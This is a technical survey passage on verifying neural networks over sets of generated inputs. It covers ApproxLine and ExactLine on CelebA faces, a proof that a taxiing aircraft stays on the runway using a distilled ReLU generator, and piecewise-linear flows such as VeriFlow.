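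Cutting the set takes little computation because it is one-dimensional. A layer of 784 ReLUs can cut a line into at most 785 pieces, far fewer than it can cut a plane into. But the next layer can cut every piece again, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) gives a computational complexity of order (N²)ᴸ for L layers of N neurons, which is polynomial in N if the depth is fixed, compared with (2ᴺ)ᴸ for complete verification over a region.

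Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the growth in the number of segments was not a serious problem for classifiers. Mirman and colleagues say decoders are harder because the path of images they produce bends so much, and better decoders produce more segments. They suggest thinking of the number of segments as the decoder's "generative resolution".

### Replacing short segments with boxes

ApproxLine follows the same procedure but replaces some segments with boxes. The verifier propagates each box through the remaining layers using interval arithmetic. A box never splits, so that part of the chain stops growing. The verifier can also merge neighbouring boxes into one larger box. The result is still sound because the segments and boxes together form a relaxation.

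ApproxLine is equivalent to ExactLine if it never makes a box, and to plain interval arithmetic if it puts a box around the initial segment. ApproxLine and ExactLine are so similar that *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023), a collection of code for certification experiments, switches from GenProve to ExactLine by changing a single setting.

The main difficulty is choosing which segments to replace with boxes. A box around a long diagonal segment is mostly empty space, whereas a box around a few short neighbouring segments adds little. Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine goes through every chain with more than 1,000 points, turning segments into boxes until it reaches one that is too long or has passed a set share of the chain's points. It then merges the boxes from that stretch, leaves the next segment unchanged and starts again. The parameter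 p sets the length limit as a percentile, so with p = 0.02 only the shortest 2% of segments qualify. A second parameter, k, limits each stretch to about 1/k of the points.

### From segments to probabilities

When a property holds on most but not all of the line, ApproxLine can bound the fraction on which it holds, which equals the probability that it holds at a point chosen uniformly at random.

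To do this, it gives the initial segment a weight of 1. When it cuts a segment, it divides the weight among the new pieces in proportion to their lengths. Affine maps stretch a segment evenly, so the points on each piece remain uniformly distributed. When a box replaces several segments, the box gets their total weight, but the information about how that weight is spread inside it is lost.

Let D be the set of acceptable outputs, and let e be the total weight of the parts of segments that lie in D. The verifier can compute e exactly by cutting the segments at the boundary of D. All the weight of a box inside D counts as acceptable, and none of the weight of a box outside D does. If a box lies partly in D, the acceptable share of its weight could be anything from none to all. The bounds are therefore

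lower = e + total weight of the boxes entirely inside D
upper = e + total weight of the boxes that overlap D

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is the total weight of the boxes that cross the boundary. A crude box that doesn't cross the boundary adds nothing to this gap, so ApproxLine can discard a lot of detail and still give narrow bounds.

Mirman and colleagues illustrate this with images of two pixels. The decoder turns the latent line into a chain through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). Its four segments have weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. (These are shares of the latent line, so they need not match the lengths of the segments in the image space.)

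The classifier begins with a ReLU layer, which splits the first and third segments at their midpoints, where they cross zero. The chain now has six segments, with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The first five are short and close together, so ApproxLine replaces them with a box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5) with weight 0.6. It now stores four points instead of seven, two for the box and two for the remaining segment.

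If a and b are the two values after the ReLU layer, the scores of the two classes are

s₁ = 0.5a + 0.5b
s₂ = a − 0.25b

In the box, s₁ is at least 1 and s₂ is at most 0.5, so class 1 wins everywhere. The remaining segment runs from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2), where s₁ is 2.75 and s₂ is 3, so class 2 wins at that end. If the verifier counts only whole regions, the lower bound on the probability of class 1 is the box's weight, 0.6, and the upper bound is 1.

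Cutting the segment at the boundary gives tighter bounds. The difference s₁ − s₂ falls linearly from 2.875 to −0.25, so it is positive on 92% of the segment. Then e = 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.368, and both bounds become 0.968, so the box loses no precision in this case. A single convex set around the whole chain would have contained points of both classes, giving bounds of 0 and 1.

### Experiments on faces

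The main experiments used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". Mirman and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32 or 64 latent dimensions on 64 × 64-pixel versions of the photographs. They also trained an attribute detector, which detects an attribute if the corresponding output is positive. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the detector 24,676, so the combined network had nearly 100,000.

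They measured what they call attribute consistency, the fraction of the line on which the detector gives the same answer for an attribute as it does at the first end. Because the reference is the detector's own answer on the decoded image at that end, a detector that was wrong along the entire line would score a perfect 1.

The test set consisted of 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same celebrity with the same attribute labels. Every method had 60 seconds per problem on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. If a method ran out of time or memory, its lower and upper bounds counted as 0 and 1.

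| Method | Guarantee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope | Certain | The fastest method, but proved nothing |
| Exact analysis (ApproxLine without boxes) | Certain | Often ran out of memory |
| Random sampling | 99.99% confidence | Often ran out of time |
| ApproxLine, p = 0.02 and k = 100 | Certain | Average width below 0.002, in under 30 seconds |

The comparison holds sampling to a rather strict standard. Mirman and colleagues required an interval narrower than 0.002, to match ApproxLine's best result. At 99.99% confidence, that takes about 3.8 million decoded images if the true fraction is one half. An interval of 0.02 would take about a hundredth as many. They also treated a run that timed out as giving no information, although its samples would have given a usable estimate. However, ApproxLine can prove that an attribute stays the same on the whole line, which no number of samples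 can do.

More precise zonotope methods needed too much memory to run on the CelebA networks, so Mirman and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits. The networks in this test had about 19,000 neurons according to the layer sizes in the appendix, although the main text gives a much larger number. Zonotope and DeepZono, an implementation of the DeepZ relaxation, again proved nothing on any of the 100 pairs. This fits the argument about averages but does not confirm it, since zonotopes also lose precision at every undecided ReLU. Exact analysis solved all the problems and took a little over twice as long as ApproxLine. So the boxes only save time on networks of this size, and become necessary on larger ones.

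In the head-turning test, Mirman and colleagues compared four autoencoders on one photograph and its mirror image. None of the 40 attributes describes the direction of the head, so ideally all of them would stay the same. Even in the worst case, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 stayed the same along the whole line. The remaining attributes did change somewhere on the line, so loose bounds did not cause these failures. An adversarially trained autoencoder with 64 latent dimensions performed best.

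The probability bounds in this test were less than 0.000003 wide, and each took 30 to 50 seconds to compute. Mirman and colleagues describe such bounds as correct with certainty, but they don't mention allowing for rounding errors, which DeepZ and DeepPoly both do. Rounding could matter when the bounds are this narrow.

Another test added a moustache to a face. Subtracting the average encoding of faces without an attribute from the average encoding of faces with it gives a direction in latent space that roughly corresponds to the attribute. Mirman and colleagues computed this direction for moustaches from 80,000 training images and moved one face's encoding along it. They proved that the detector's answers for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed the same along the whole line. For "NoBeard", the detector kept its original answer on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the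 line.

Yuan and colleagues later used GenProve to test a face recognition network, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. They took 100 pairs of CelebA photographs and used a generator to alter one photograph in each pair. When the generator turned the head, the bounds on the share of the line where the network kept its answer were 97.6% and 100%. When it changed the eyes, for instance by closing them or adding glasses, the bounds were 60.3% and 69.7%. These bounds are far wider than those in the 2020 experiments, so one shouldn't expect a width of 0.002 on every network.

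### What happens at a sigmoid

The method relies on piecewise linearity each time it computes a new segment from two endpoints. For example, two pixels might have values before the output layer that run along a segment from (0, −4) to (4, 0). A sigmoid maps the endpoints to about (0.50, 0.02) and (0.98, 0.50). It maps the segment's midpoint, (2, −2), to about (0.88, 0.12), but the midpoint of the straight line between the new endpoints is about (0.74, 0.26). The true outputs lie on a curve, and a verifier that replaced the curve with the straight line would be unsound.

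More cuts would not make the line exact. The next layer would also be difficult, because the verifier would have to solve an equation with a sum of many sigmoids to find where one of its neurons changes sign, instead of computing a/(a − b).

The sigmoid is increasing, so applying it to a box's lower and upper limits gives the exact new limits. A sound version of ApproxLine could therefore cut the line into short pieces, put a box around each before the sigmoid, and continue with interval arithmetic. But all the weight would then be in boxes, so the bounds would be narrow only if the boxes were small enough to stay on one side of the classifier's decision boundary.

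The 2020 experiments avoided the issue because their decoder had no sigmoid at the end. It consisted of two fully connected layers and two transposed convolutions (layers that enlarge an image), with ReLUs between them, and the last transposed convolution produced the pixels directly. This made the decoder piecewise linear, but its pixel values could fall below 0 or above 1.

Yuan and colleagues instead replaced the sigmoid in their generators with

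max(0, 1 − max(0, t))

which is 1 for negative t, falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1, and stays there. It slopes in the opposite direction to a sigmoid, but the layer before it can learn to compensate. They report that the change does not affect what the generator can do. It allowed them to run ExactLine on generators of handwritten digits followed by classifiers of up to six layers, at less than 4 seconds per image. One classifier kept its answer under rotations of up to 72.3 degrees on average, and the same design trained on rotated, shifted and rescaled digits reached 90 degrees.

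### Which network is on trial

The bounds describe the decoder and the detector together, so they do not show which network is responsible for low attribute consistency. If the detector is reliable, the fault is in the decoder, and vice versa. Mirman and colleagues accept either reading, and add that someone who trusts neither network can still check whether the two agree.

This choice matters in the moustache test, where the detector changed its answer on "NoBeard" over about 16.5% of the line. The decoder may have started to draw a beard along with the moustache, in which case the detector was right to change its answer, or it may have drawn only a moustache, which the detector mistook for a beard. Narrower bounds would not help to tell which happened, but looking at a few of the decoded images might.

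A successful proof can also be misleading. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, point out that the decoder's images may be blurrier and less varied than real photographs. If the decoder cannot generate glasses, for example, the proof may suggest that glasses don't affect the classifier.

Hanspal and Lomuscio's alternative leaves the decoder out of the proof. They attach an invertible encoder to the features that the classifier's early layers compute, and define the line or region in the encoder's output space. The verifier then passes this set through the encoder's inverse and the classifier's remaining layers, which takes much less computation than going through a decoder. They need the decoder only to draw counterexamples. They acknowledge the possible objection that the test now depends partly on the network being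 tested.

### The limits of a line

Yuan and colleagues object that a line between two encodings may not represent the change the user has in mind. For example, a face may change gender as it turns, or a generator may produce an image rotated by 90 degrees between an original and a copy rotated by 30 degrees. The user also needs both end images, and someone with a photograph of a dog lying down may not have one of the same dog standing up.

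Their system, GCert, starts from a single image and looks for directions in latent space that each change one feature. It also retrains the generator with a penalty intended to make the changes gradual, by keeping each image on a line close to whichever end it is nearer. Taken to the extreme, this would bring back the double exposure, since the most gradual path between two images is the straight one through their average. The penalty therefore has to compete with the ordinary training objective. (In both the published formula and the released code, the term for the starting image has a minus sign where this description calls for a plus.)

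Even if the line is well chosen, the proof covers only the points on it, not nearby latent vectors or other paths between the same two images. The percentages also assume that every point on the line is equally likely, so they are not the chance of failure on a randomly generated image. Estimating that chance requires bounds over the Gaussian distribution of latent vectors.

The exact method can in principle extend to more dimensions, but the pieces become polygons or polyhedra and their number rises steeply. Varying several features independently requires a region with volume, such as the box of latent vectors that Katz and colleagues used for their aircraft controller.

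## Replacing a convolutional generator with a small ReLU network

Katz and colleagues set out to verify a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Their proof covers a box of latent vectors instead of a line, but it still relies on a generator built only from affine layers and ReLUs. To get one, they first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a smaller ReLU network to copy it.

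### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft rolls down a runway at 5 m/s. Its state consists of the crosstrack position p, which is its distance in metres to one side of the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the runway. Once a second, a camera on the right wing takes a picture. A small network estimates p and θ from the picture, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, with all angles in degrees:

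φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

For example, if the aircraft is 5 m off centre and parallel to the runway, and the estimates are correct, φ is −3.7°. Over the next second the aircraft turns 3.7° towards the centreline and moves about 15 cm closer to it.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer designed the network in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) to use as few ReLUs as possible without losing accuracy. They cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, divided the rest into 128 blocks, and averaged the 16 brightest pixels in each block. This reduced a 200 × 360 colour picture to an 8 × 16 greyscale one, which a network with only 32 ReLUs could process.

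Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, and that the controller brings it close to the centre. Both properties depend on many successive steering decisions, because each decision changes the next picture. The proof therefore requires the reachable set, which is all the states the aircraft can reach from a given set of starting states.

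It also needs a description of the pictures the camera might take in each state. Katz and colleagues provided this with the combined network from the first section, in which a conditional generator turns p, θ and two latent variables into a picture and the controller turns the picture into a steering angle. The latent variables account for differences between pictures taken in the same state. For example, the dashes of the centreline appear in different places as the aircraft rolls forward.

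### Copying the convolutional generator

Katz and colleagues first trained a deep convolutional GAN (DCGAN) on 10,000 pictures labelled with the aircraft's state. Verifiers could in principle handle its convolutions, but most at the time accepted only fully connected ReLU networks. The team therefore wanted a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of fully connected layers, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the MLP has 232,000 parameters and the DCGAN has 2.76 million.

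They tried two ways of training the MLP. One was to train it against a discriminator, as they had done with the DCGAN. This led to mode collapse, a common failure in which the generator returns nearly the same picture whatever the latent variables are. Mode collapse is especially misleading in verification. If the latent variables have almost no effect, the proof is easier but covers hardly any variation in the pictures, and the verifier's output does not reveal the problem.

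The other way was supervised. Katz and colleagues gave both networks the same state s = (p, θ) and the same latent vector z, and trained the MLP to reduce

L = average over s and z of d(G_MLP(s, z), G_DCGAN(s, z))

where d measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two pictures. Training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one is called distillation. It needs no discriminator, and the DCGAN can supply as many examples as the training requires. It also discourages mode collapse, because the DCGAN's picture changes with z, so an MLP that ignored z would have a higher loss. The supervised MLP kept the variety that the adversarial one had lost, and Katz and colleagues used it for the proof.

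Akinwande and colleagues later compared the released MLP with a DCGAN on 1,002 pictures. The root-mean-square error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0407 for the MLP and 0.0414 for the DCGAN. Distillation does not seem to have reduced accuracy much, but the comparison favours the MLP, which had learned from a DCGAN trained on all 10,000 pictures, including the 1,002 test pictures. Katz and colleagues never released that DCGAN's weights, so Akinwande and colleagues had to retrain it, and they left the test pictures out of its training data. The comparison also fixed the latent variables at the centre of their range, so it doesn't show whether the MLP reproduces the variety of the DCGAN's pictures.

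Such a small network was probably good enough largely because an 8 × 16 picture of a runway contains little detail. Akinwande and colleagues trained their own generator with only 50,000 parameters, and its error of 0.0368 was lower than that of either GAN. Distillation might lose much more on larger images.

### Bounding the steering angle

Katz and colleagues divided the states with p between −11 and 11 m and θ between −30° and 30° into a 128 × 128 grid of 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by 0.47°. For each cell, they needed the lowest and highest steering angles that the combined network can produce from any state in the cell and any allowed latent vector.

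They computed these with DeepZ, the zonotope method from the first section, and branch and bound. Here the program splits the box of inputs instead of individual ReLUs. It compares DeepZ's upper limit on the steering angle with the highest angle the network produces at a few points in the box. If the gap is large, it splits the box and bounds each part separately. It can stop splitting once the gap is small enough, and the range is sound as long as it uses DeepZ's limit. The program bounds the lowest angle the same way.

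In the proof, each latent variable ranged only from −0.8 to 0.8. Trimming the latent range is a common way to exclude a generator's least realistic pictures, which tend to come from the outer parts of the range. This matters because a single smeared picture that made the controller steer the wrong way would widen the range of steering angles for its cell, and could make the proof fail for other cells that lead to it. But the proof no longer covers real pictures that the generator could reproduce only from the excluded part of the range.

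The next step was to work out where the aircraft could be a second later. The heading after one second increases with both the current heading and the steering angle, so Katz and colleagues got an upper limit on the new heading by combining the highest current heading in the cell with the highest steering angle. This is sound but pessimistic, because the steering rule responds to a higher heading with a lower angle, and the two highest values can't normally occur together.

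As a rough calculation, suppose the network estimates p and θ perfectly. Within one cell, φ then varies by about 0.33° and the heading θ by 0.47°. The method adds these to get a range of 0.80° for the next heading. But the heading after one second is approximately θ + φ = 0.56θ − 0.74p, which varies by only 0.39° over the cell, so the method's range is about twice as wide as it should be after a single step. The method adds further error by treating every cell that overlaps this range as fully reachable.

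### Staying on the runway

These calculations produce a graph with an arrow from each cell to every cell the aircraft might reach next. Once the graph is complete, the proof no longer involves the neural networks.

Katz and colleagues worked backwards to find which starting cells are safe. They marked every cell off the runway, then every cell with an arrow to a marked cell, and repeated the second step until no more cells could be marked. No path of any length leads off the runway from a cell that remains unmarked. This holds even if the latent variables change arbitrarily from one second to the next, which is a stricter condition than necessary because the real view changes fairly regularly as the aircraft rolls forward.

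The analysis guaranteed that an aircraft starting in the interior cells of the grid would stay on the runway, but it was inconclusive for cells near the runway's edge. Katz's (2023) thesis defence slides, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, label such cells "potentially unsafe". Some are unsafe even with perfect estimates. For example, an aircraft 9 m from the centreline and pointing 30° outwards moves sideways at 2.5 m/s and would leave the runway in about half a second. Other cells may be marked only because the bounds are pessimistic, and the backward analysis can't distinguish these from the unsafe ones.

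For the second property, Katz and colleagues worked forwards from every state with p between −10 and 10 m and θ between −10° and 10°. At each step, they followed the arrows from all the cells the aircraft could be in. The reachable set shrank towards the centre of the runway and stopped changing after 16 seconds. Once a step leaves the set unchanged, all later steps do too, so the aircraft stays in this set. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, report 22 seconds for their own run of the method.

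This second result does not imply the first. The starting set includes an aircraft at the edge of the runway, pointing 10° outwards. With perfect estimates, it would go roughly 0.4 m over the edge before turning back. It would then end up near the centre, as the second property requires.

Both results assume that the controller acts once a second. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that a faster controller usually steers better but is harder to verify. A faster controller takes more steps in the same time, and each step adds approximation error, so the area that can be proved safe gets smaller. They replaced the controller in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin to analyse an aircraft that adjusts its steering continuously.

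### Pictures the generator cannot make

The most important objection to the proof is that it covers only the pictures the generator can produce. If the camera takes any other picture, the controller may steer at an angle outside the range computed for that cell. The aircraft could then move to a cell that the graph does not connect to the current one, and neither result would hold.

For each state, the generator's pictures form a surface with at most two dimensions in a space of 128 dimensions. A real picture will practically never lie exactly on that surface, if only because of small differences in brightness. Taken literally, the theorem covers almost no real pictures. It is useful only if the generated pictures are close to the real ones and the controller responds similarly to pictures that are close to each other.

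Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to the generator's pictures. Their reply is to measure how well those pictures cover the real ones. For each training picture xᵢ, taken in state sᵢ, they find the distance to the nearest generated picture:

dᵢ = minimum over z of ‖xᵢ − G(sᵢ, z)‖

The recall at a tolerance ε is the share of training pictures for which dᵢ is at most ε. The search must keep the state fixed. Otherwise, a picture taken 3 m left of the centreline might count as covered because it resembles a picture generated for 2 m, although the proof covers the steering for that generated picture only at 2 m. The search should also keep the latent variables within ±0.8, or recall will include pictures that the proof does not cover.

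The name comes from the distinction between recall, the share of real pictures that the generator can reproduce, and precision, the share of generated pictures that are realistic. Recall matters more for safety, because a real picture that the generator can't reproduce can hide a real danger, whereas an unrealistic generated picture can only make the proof fail unnecessarily. Recall also helps in choosing between generators, and Katz's slides compare the recall curves of two versions.

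It is much less useful as evidence that the aircraft is safe. It is measured on the training pictures, and a generator could match those closely and still do badly on new ones. A separate set of test pictures would help detect this, but pictures from the same simulator would not show what happens on a different runway, at night or with skid marks on the ground.

A second problem is that recall is an average over pictures, whereas a safe run needs every picture to be covered. If 1% of pictures fell outside the tolerance, independently of each other, about 15% of 16-second runs would include at least one. The misses are unlikely to be independent, though. If they all occurred in one kind of light, most runs would have none and a few would have many in a row.

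Third, a small distance between two pictures doesn't guarantee similar steering. Julian and colleagues searched for slight changes to the pictures that would make their controller fail, and found that changing each pixel by at most 0.028 was enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. In the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, the MLP's typical error was larger, about 0.041 per pixel, though choosing the best latent vector for each picture would reduce it.

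Julian and colleagues used a verifier to find the most harmful change at each step, so their result is a worst case. When they instead took the most harmful of 5,000 random changes, the aircraft stayed within 5 m of the centreline, even with a limit of 0.035 per pixel. The verifier's changes darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway and worked best where the aircraft crossed the centreline between two dashes. A generator's errors are not random noise, and a generator that blurs thin lines could plausibly make errors of this kind.

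### Adding a margin for the generator's errors

One could try to close the gap by including the generator's error in the proof. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that every real picture lies within a distance ε of some generated picture for the same state. They prove that a controller that is safe on all pictures within ε of the generated ones is then also safe on the real ones. If the computed set of states contains the aircraft's true state at one time step, then some generated picture for that set is within ε of what the camera sees, so the computed set at the next time step also contains the true state.

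The assumption requires 100% recall at tolerance ε on all possible pictures. It also makes the proof harder, because the verifier must again handle small independent changes to every pixel, which the generator was meant to avoid. For the controller of Julian and colleagues, even a margin of 0.028 per pixel would be too large.

There is also no way to establish the assumption for a real camera. Ma and colleagues searched for the best latent vector for each picture in a test set and reported the average error. The average can be small even if a few pictures are far from anything the generator produces, and the theorem depends on the largest error. The average fell rapidly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. The two variables in the taxiing study may therefore have been too few, but every extra variable increases the computation needed to split the input box.

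*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) avoids the need for a generator by replacing both the camera and the network that reads its pictures with a table giving the probability of each estimate in each state. The result is a probability of failure instead of a proof for every picture, and it still depends on how representative the data are.

The taxiing proof is still useful despite these limits. Simulation also covers only the pictures that the simulator produces, and only finitely many of them, while the proof covers infinitely many pictures in every state, in every possible order. It can therefore rule out controller failures that many simulated runs might miss, as long as those failures occur on pictures the generator can make.

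### The copy and the original

The proof holds for the distilled MLP but not necessarily for the DCGAN. The distillation loss is an average, so the two networks may differ considerably for some states and latent vectors. Transferring the proof to the DCGAN would require an upper bound on the difference between the networks over the whole input box, and a proof that the controller tolerates a difference of that size. Finding the bound is itself a verification problem involving the DCGAN, which Katz and colleagues replaced because most verifiers could not handle it.

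This hardly matters for the aircraft, because the DCGAN was only a model of the camera and the MLP can replace it. One can measure the MLP's recall against the real pictures, without using the DCGAN.

A proof about a ReLU copy would leave open whether the original generator has the same property. This matters to someone who wants to verify a particular generator, such as an image model that people already use. Distillation therefore doesn't remove the piecewise-linear restriction for existing generators, and for new ones it may be simpler to train a piecewise-linear generator from the start.

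## Generators built to be piecewise linear

Someone who needs a generator only to describe realistic inputs can choose one that the verifier can handle. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) did this with the decoder of a variational autoencoder, to keep verifiers from reporting counterexamples that are only noise.

### A small decoder in front of the classifier

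Some requirements apply to every possible input. For example, whenever a clothing classifier labels an image "sneaker", it should score "sandal" higher than "shirt". This requirement almost certainly fails for some greyscale images of 784 pixels, because most such images look like static, which the classifier was not trained to score sensibly.

Toledo and colleagues put a decoder in front of the classifier and limited each latent variable to the range from −3 to 3. Only one of their three verifiers supported sigmoids, so they replaced the sigmoid at the decoder's output with

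max(0, 1 − max(0, 0.5 − 0.25t))

This function is 0 up to t = −2, rises linearly to 1 at t = 2, and stays there. It never differs from the sigmoid by more than 0.12. The decoder was tiny, with two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons.

They tested 20 properties five times each, using the three verifiers and four attack programs, which search for counterexamples but can't prove that a property holds. They estimated how realistic the counterexamples were by computation rather than human judgment. They passed each image through a second, larger autoencoder 100 times and measured how similar the reconstructions were to the original, assuming that an image unlike the training data would come back changed. The median similarity was under 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it. Most of the images found with the decoder somewhat resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

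This score probably overstates how realistic the decoder's images are. The decoder's counterexamples tended to score higher than genuine test images, though they can hardly be more realistic. A likelier explanation is that a small decoder makes smooth, blurry images, which autoencoders reproduce well.

The decoder reduced the number of counterexamples only moderately. The most successful attack found a counterexample in 85 of 100 runs without the decoder and in 71 with it. But the decoder also made some proofs possible. No verifier could prove any of the properties over all images, but one of them, nnenum, proved 25 problems over the decoder's images. That count must include repeated runs, since there were only 20 properties.

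Toledo and colleagues also tried a drone controller with 475,000 neurons, which was too large for the verifiers, so they could only attack it. Without a generator, the attack found violations of all ten properties in every one of 50 runs. It found 28 violations with an autoencoder's decoder and nine with an adversarially trained generator. The generated pictures contained roads, trees and horizons. Violations may be rarer on such pictures, or the attack may work less well through a deep generator.

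Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, obtained proofs for two controllers of realistic design, one of them a ResNet18. Their system, SEVIN, encodes images from a driving simulator into eight latent variables and groups the encodings by steering angle. It builds a convex polytope around each group, and α,β-CROWN then checks, for example, that the controller steers right on every image the decoder produces from the right-turn polytope. All five properties held for both controllers, and each proof took less than a second. When the autoencoder was trained on images whose brightness varied by up to 50%, the ResNet18 failed two of the five.

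Proofs with pixel noise took roughly ten times as long, but they covered different sets of images, so the speeds are not directly comparable. Parameshwaran and Wang's supporting theorem assumes ReLU layers throughout, although their decoder ends in a sigmoid. α,β-CROWN can bound the sigmoid, so the sigmoid itself is not a problem. Their argument is weak where it extends the conclusion from the decoder's images to real ones.

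### Verifying features instead of images

Better decoders are usually larger, and the verifier has to analyze the whole decoder. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid this extra computation by attaching the invertible encoder described in the section on ApproxLine to the features computed by the classifier's early layers. A single fully connected layer with an invertible activation was enough for good reconstructions. Because this layer must be invertible, the latent space has as many dimensions as there are features.

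They define three kinds of latent set. A segment joins the encodings of two images, an axis set varies one dimension trained to represent a single change such as rotation, and a region is a small box around one encoding. The table gives results for 100 segments on a gender classifier with 6,000 ReLUs. Each segment joins the encodings of a 64 × 64-pixel face photograph and its mirror image. The second column counts the activations the verifier had to process.

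| What the latent set passes through | Activations | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder, then the classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder, then the classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder, then the classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | No proofs |
| Inverse of a 32-dimensional encoder, then the last layers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
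| Inverse of a 392-dimensional encoder, then the last layers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The speed-up is real, but better verification alone does not explain the higher number of proofs. The small decoder led to 39 refutations and the 32-dimensional encoder to one, so the two methods must be testing the classifier on different things. The counterexamples from the face dataset also suggest this, since only 34% of those found in latent space still fooled the full classifier after decoding. A short local search around each of the others found a valid counterexample nearby.

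Regions were much harder to verify than segments. Even with a 32-dimensional latent space, Hanspal and Lomuscio could prove robustness only up to a radius of 0.01, and for fewer than 10% of the images.

### Density and the change of variables

It is also hard to say how much of the data these latent sets cover. A box from −3 to 3 contains 99.5% of a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, but only about 25% of a 512-dimensional one, the size Toledo and colleagues used for the drone. Training a variational autoencoder also doesn't guarantee that typical images are encoded near the centre and unusual ones further out.

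Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, designed a generator to solve this problem, and Abu Zaid and colleagues presented a revised version at the AAAI conference in 2026. VeriFlow is a flow, an invertible network F that maps latent vectors to data with the same number of dimensions. For any data point x, one can compute the latent vector F⁻¹(x) and then the model's probability density:

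p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here p_B is the density of the latent vectors and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F⁻¹ at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which F⁻¹ changes volumes near x. F preserves the probability of each region it maps, so if it spreads a small latent region over twice the volume, the density halves.

Textbooks state this formula for smooth maps, but a ReLU network has kinks. Abu Zaid and colleagues prove that the formula also holds for a piecewise-linear bijection. They apply it separately on each polyhedron, where F is affine and the determinant is constant.

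A one-dimensional example shows the formula at work. Let z have the density ½e^(−|z|), known as the Laplace distribution, and let

F(z) = 2·max(0, z) − ½·max(0, −z)

so that F has slope ½ to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right. The inverse is 2x for negative x and x/2 for positive x, so the formula gives

p(x) = 2 · ½e^(−2|x|) = e^(−2|x|) for x < 0
p(x) = ½ · ½e^(−x/2) = ¼e^(−x/2) for x > 0

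Each side still has a total probability of one half, but the density drops from 1 to ¼ at zero because F squeezes the left side and stretches the right.

Suppose a user wants to verify a property on the most typical half of the data. The correct set is −0.80 < x < 0.45, where the density is above 0.2 throughout, and it comes from the asymmetric latent interval −1.61 < z < 0.22. F maps the most typical half of the latent values, |z| < ln 2 (about 0.69), to −0.35 < x < 1.39. This set also has probability one half, but it excludes points just beyond its left end, where the density is 0.5, and includes points near its right end, where the density is only 0.125. In hundreds of dimensions, with a different determinant on each of a vast number of polyhedra, the latent set that corresponds to the most typical data could be extremely complicated.

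### Bending space without stretching it

The mismatch disappears if the determinant is the same everywhere. Then p(x) is a fixed multiple of p_B(F⁻¹(x)), so a higher latent density always means a higher data density. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (2025) studies networks with this property, called uniformly scaling flows.

In one dimension, the only continuous maps of this kind are straight lines. From two dimensions on, a map can bend space without changing any volumes. The additive coupling layer, introduced in 2015 with a flow called NICE, does this by splitting the coordinates into two groups:

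y₁ = z₁
y₂ = z₂ + m(z₁)

The inverse subtracts m(y₁) from y₂, so m need not be invertible and can be any ReLU network. The layer is then piecewise linear, and its Jacobian determinant is always 1.

For example, take two latent coordinates with independent Laplace distributions and let m(z₁) = |z₁|. The most typical half of the latent vectors fills the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| < 1.68. The layer turns this diamond into a triangle with corners at (−1.68, 1.68), (1.68, 1.68) and (0, −1.68). The triangle has the same area and probability as the diamond, and every point inside it has a higher density than every point outside.

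Each such coupling layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged, so VeriFlow puts an invertible affine map A before it and A⁻¹ after it to make the layer act on mixtures of pixels. The volume changes of A and A⁻¹ cancel. Abu Zaid and colleagues also considered an architecture that uses leaky ReLUs to make the network invertible. But a leaky ReLU has two slopes, like the one-dimensional example, so the determinant would vary.

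### Verifying a stated share of the inputs

To verify a network f on the most typical share q of the model's data, one first finds the number r for which the sum of the absolute latent coordinates is below r with probability q. The verifier then checks f∘F on the set

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| < r

This set has flat sides, so linear constraints can describe it. With normally distributed latent vectors it would be a round ball, which verifiers for linear arithmetic can't represent exactly. Toledo and colleagues had to enclose theirs in a box for this reason. The flow contains only affine maps, additions and ReLUs, so a complete ReLU verifier can handle the whole problem without approximation.

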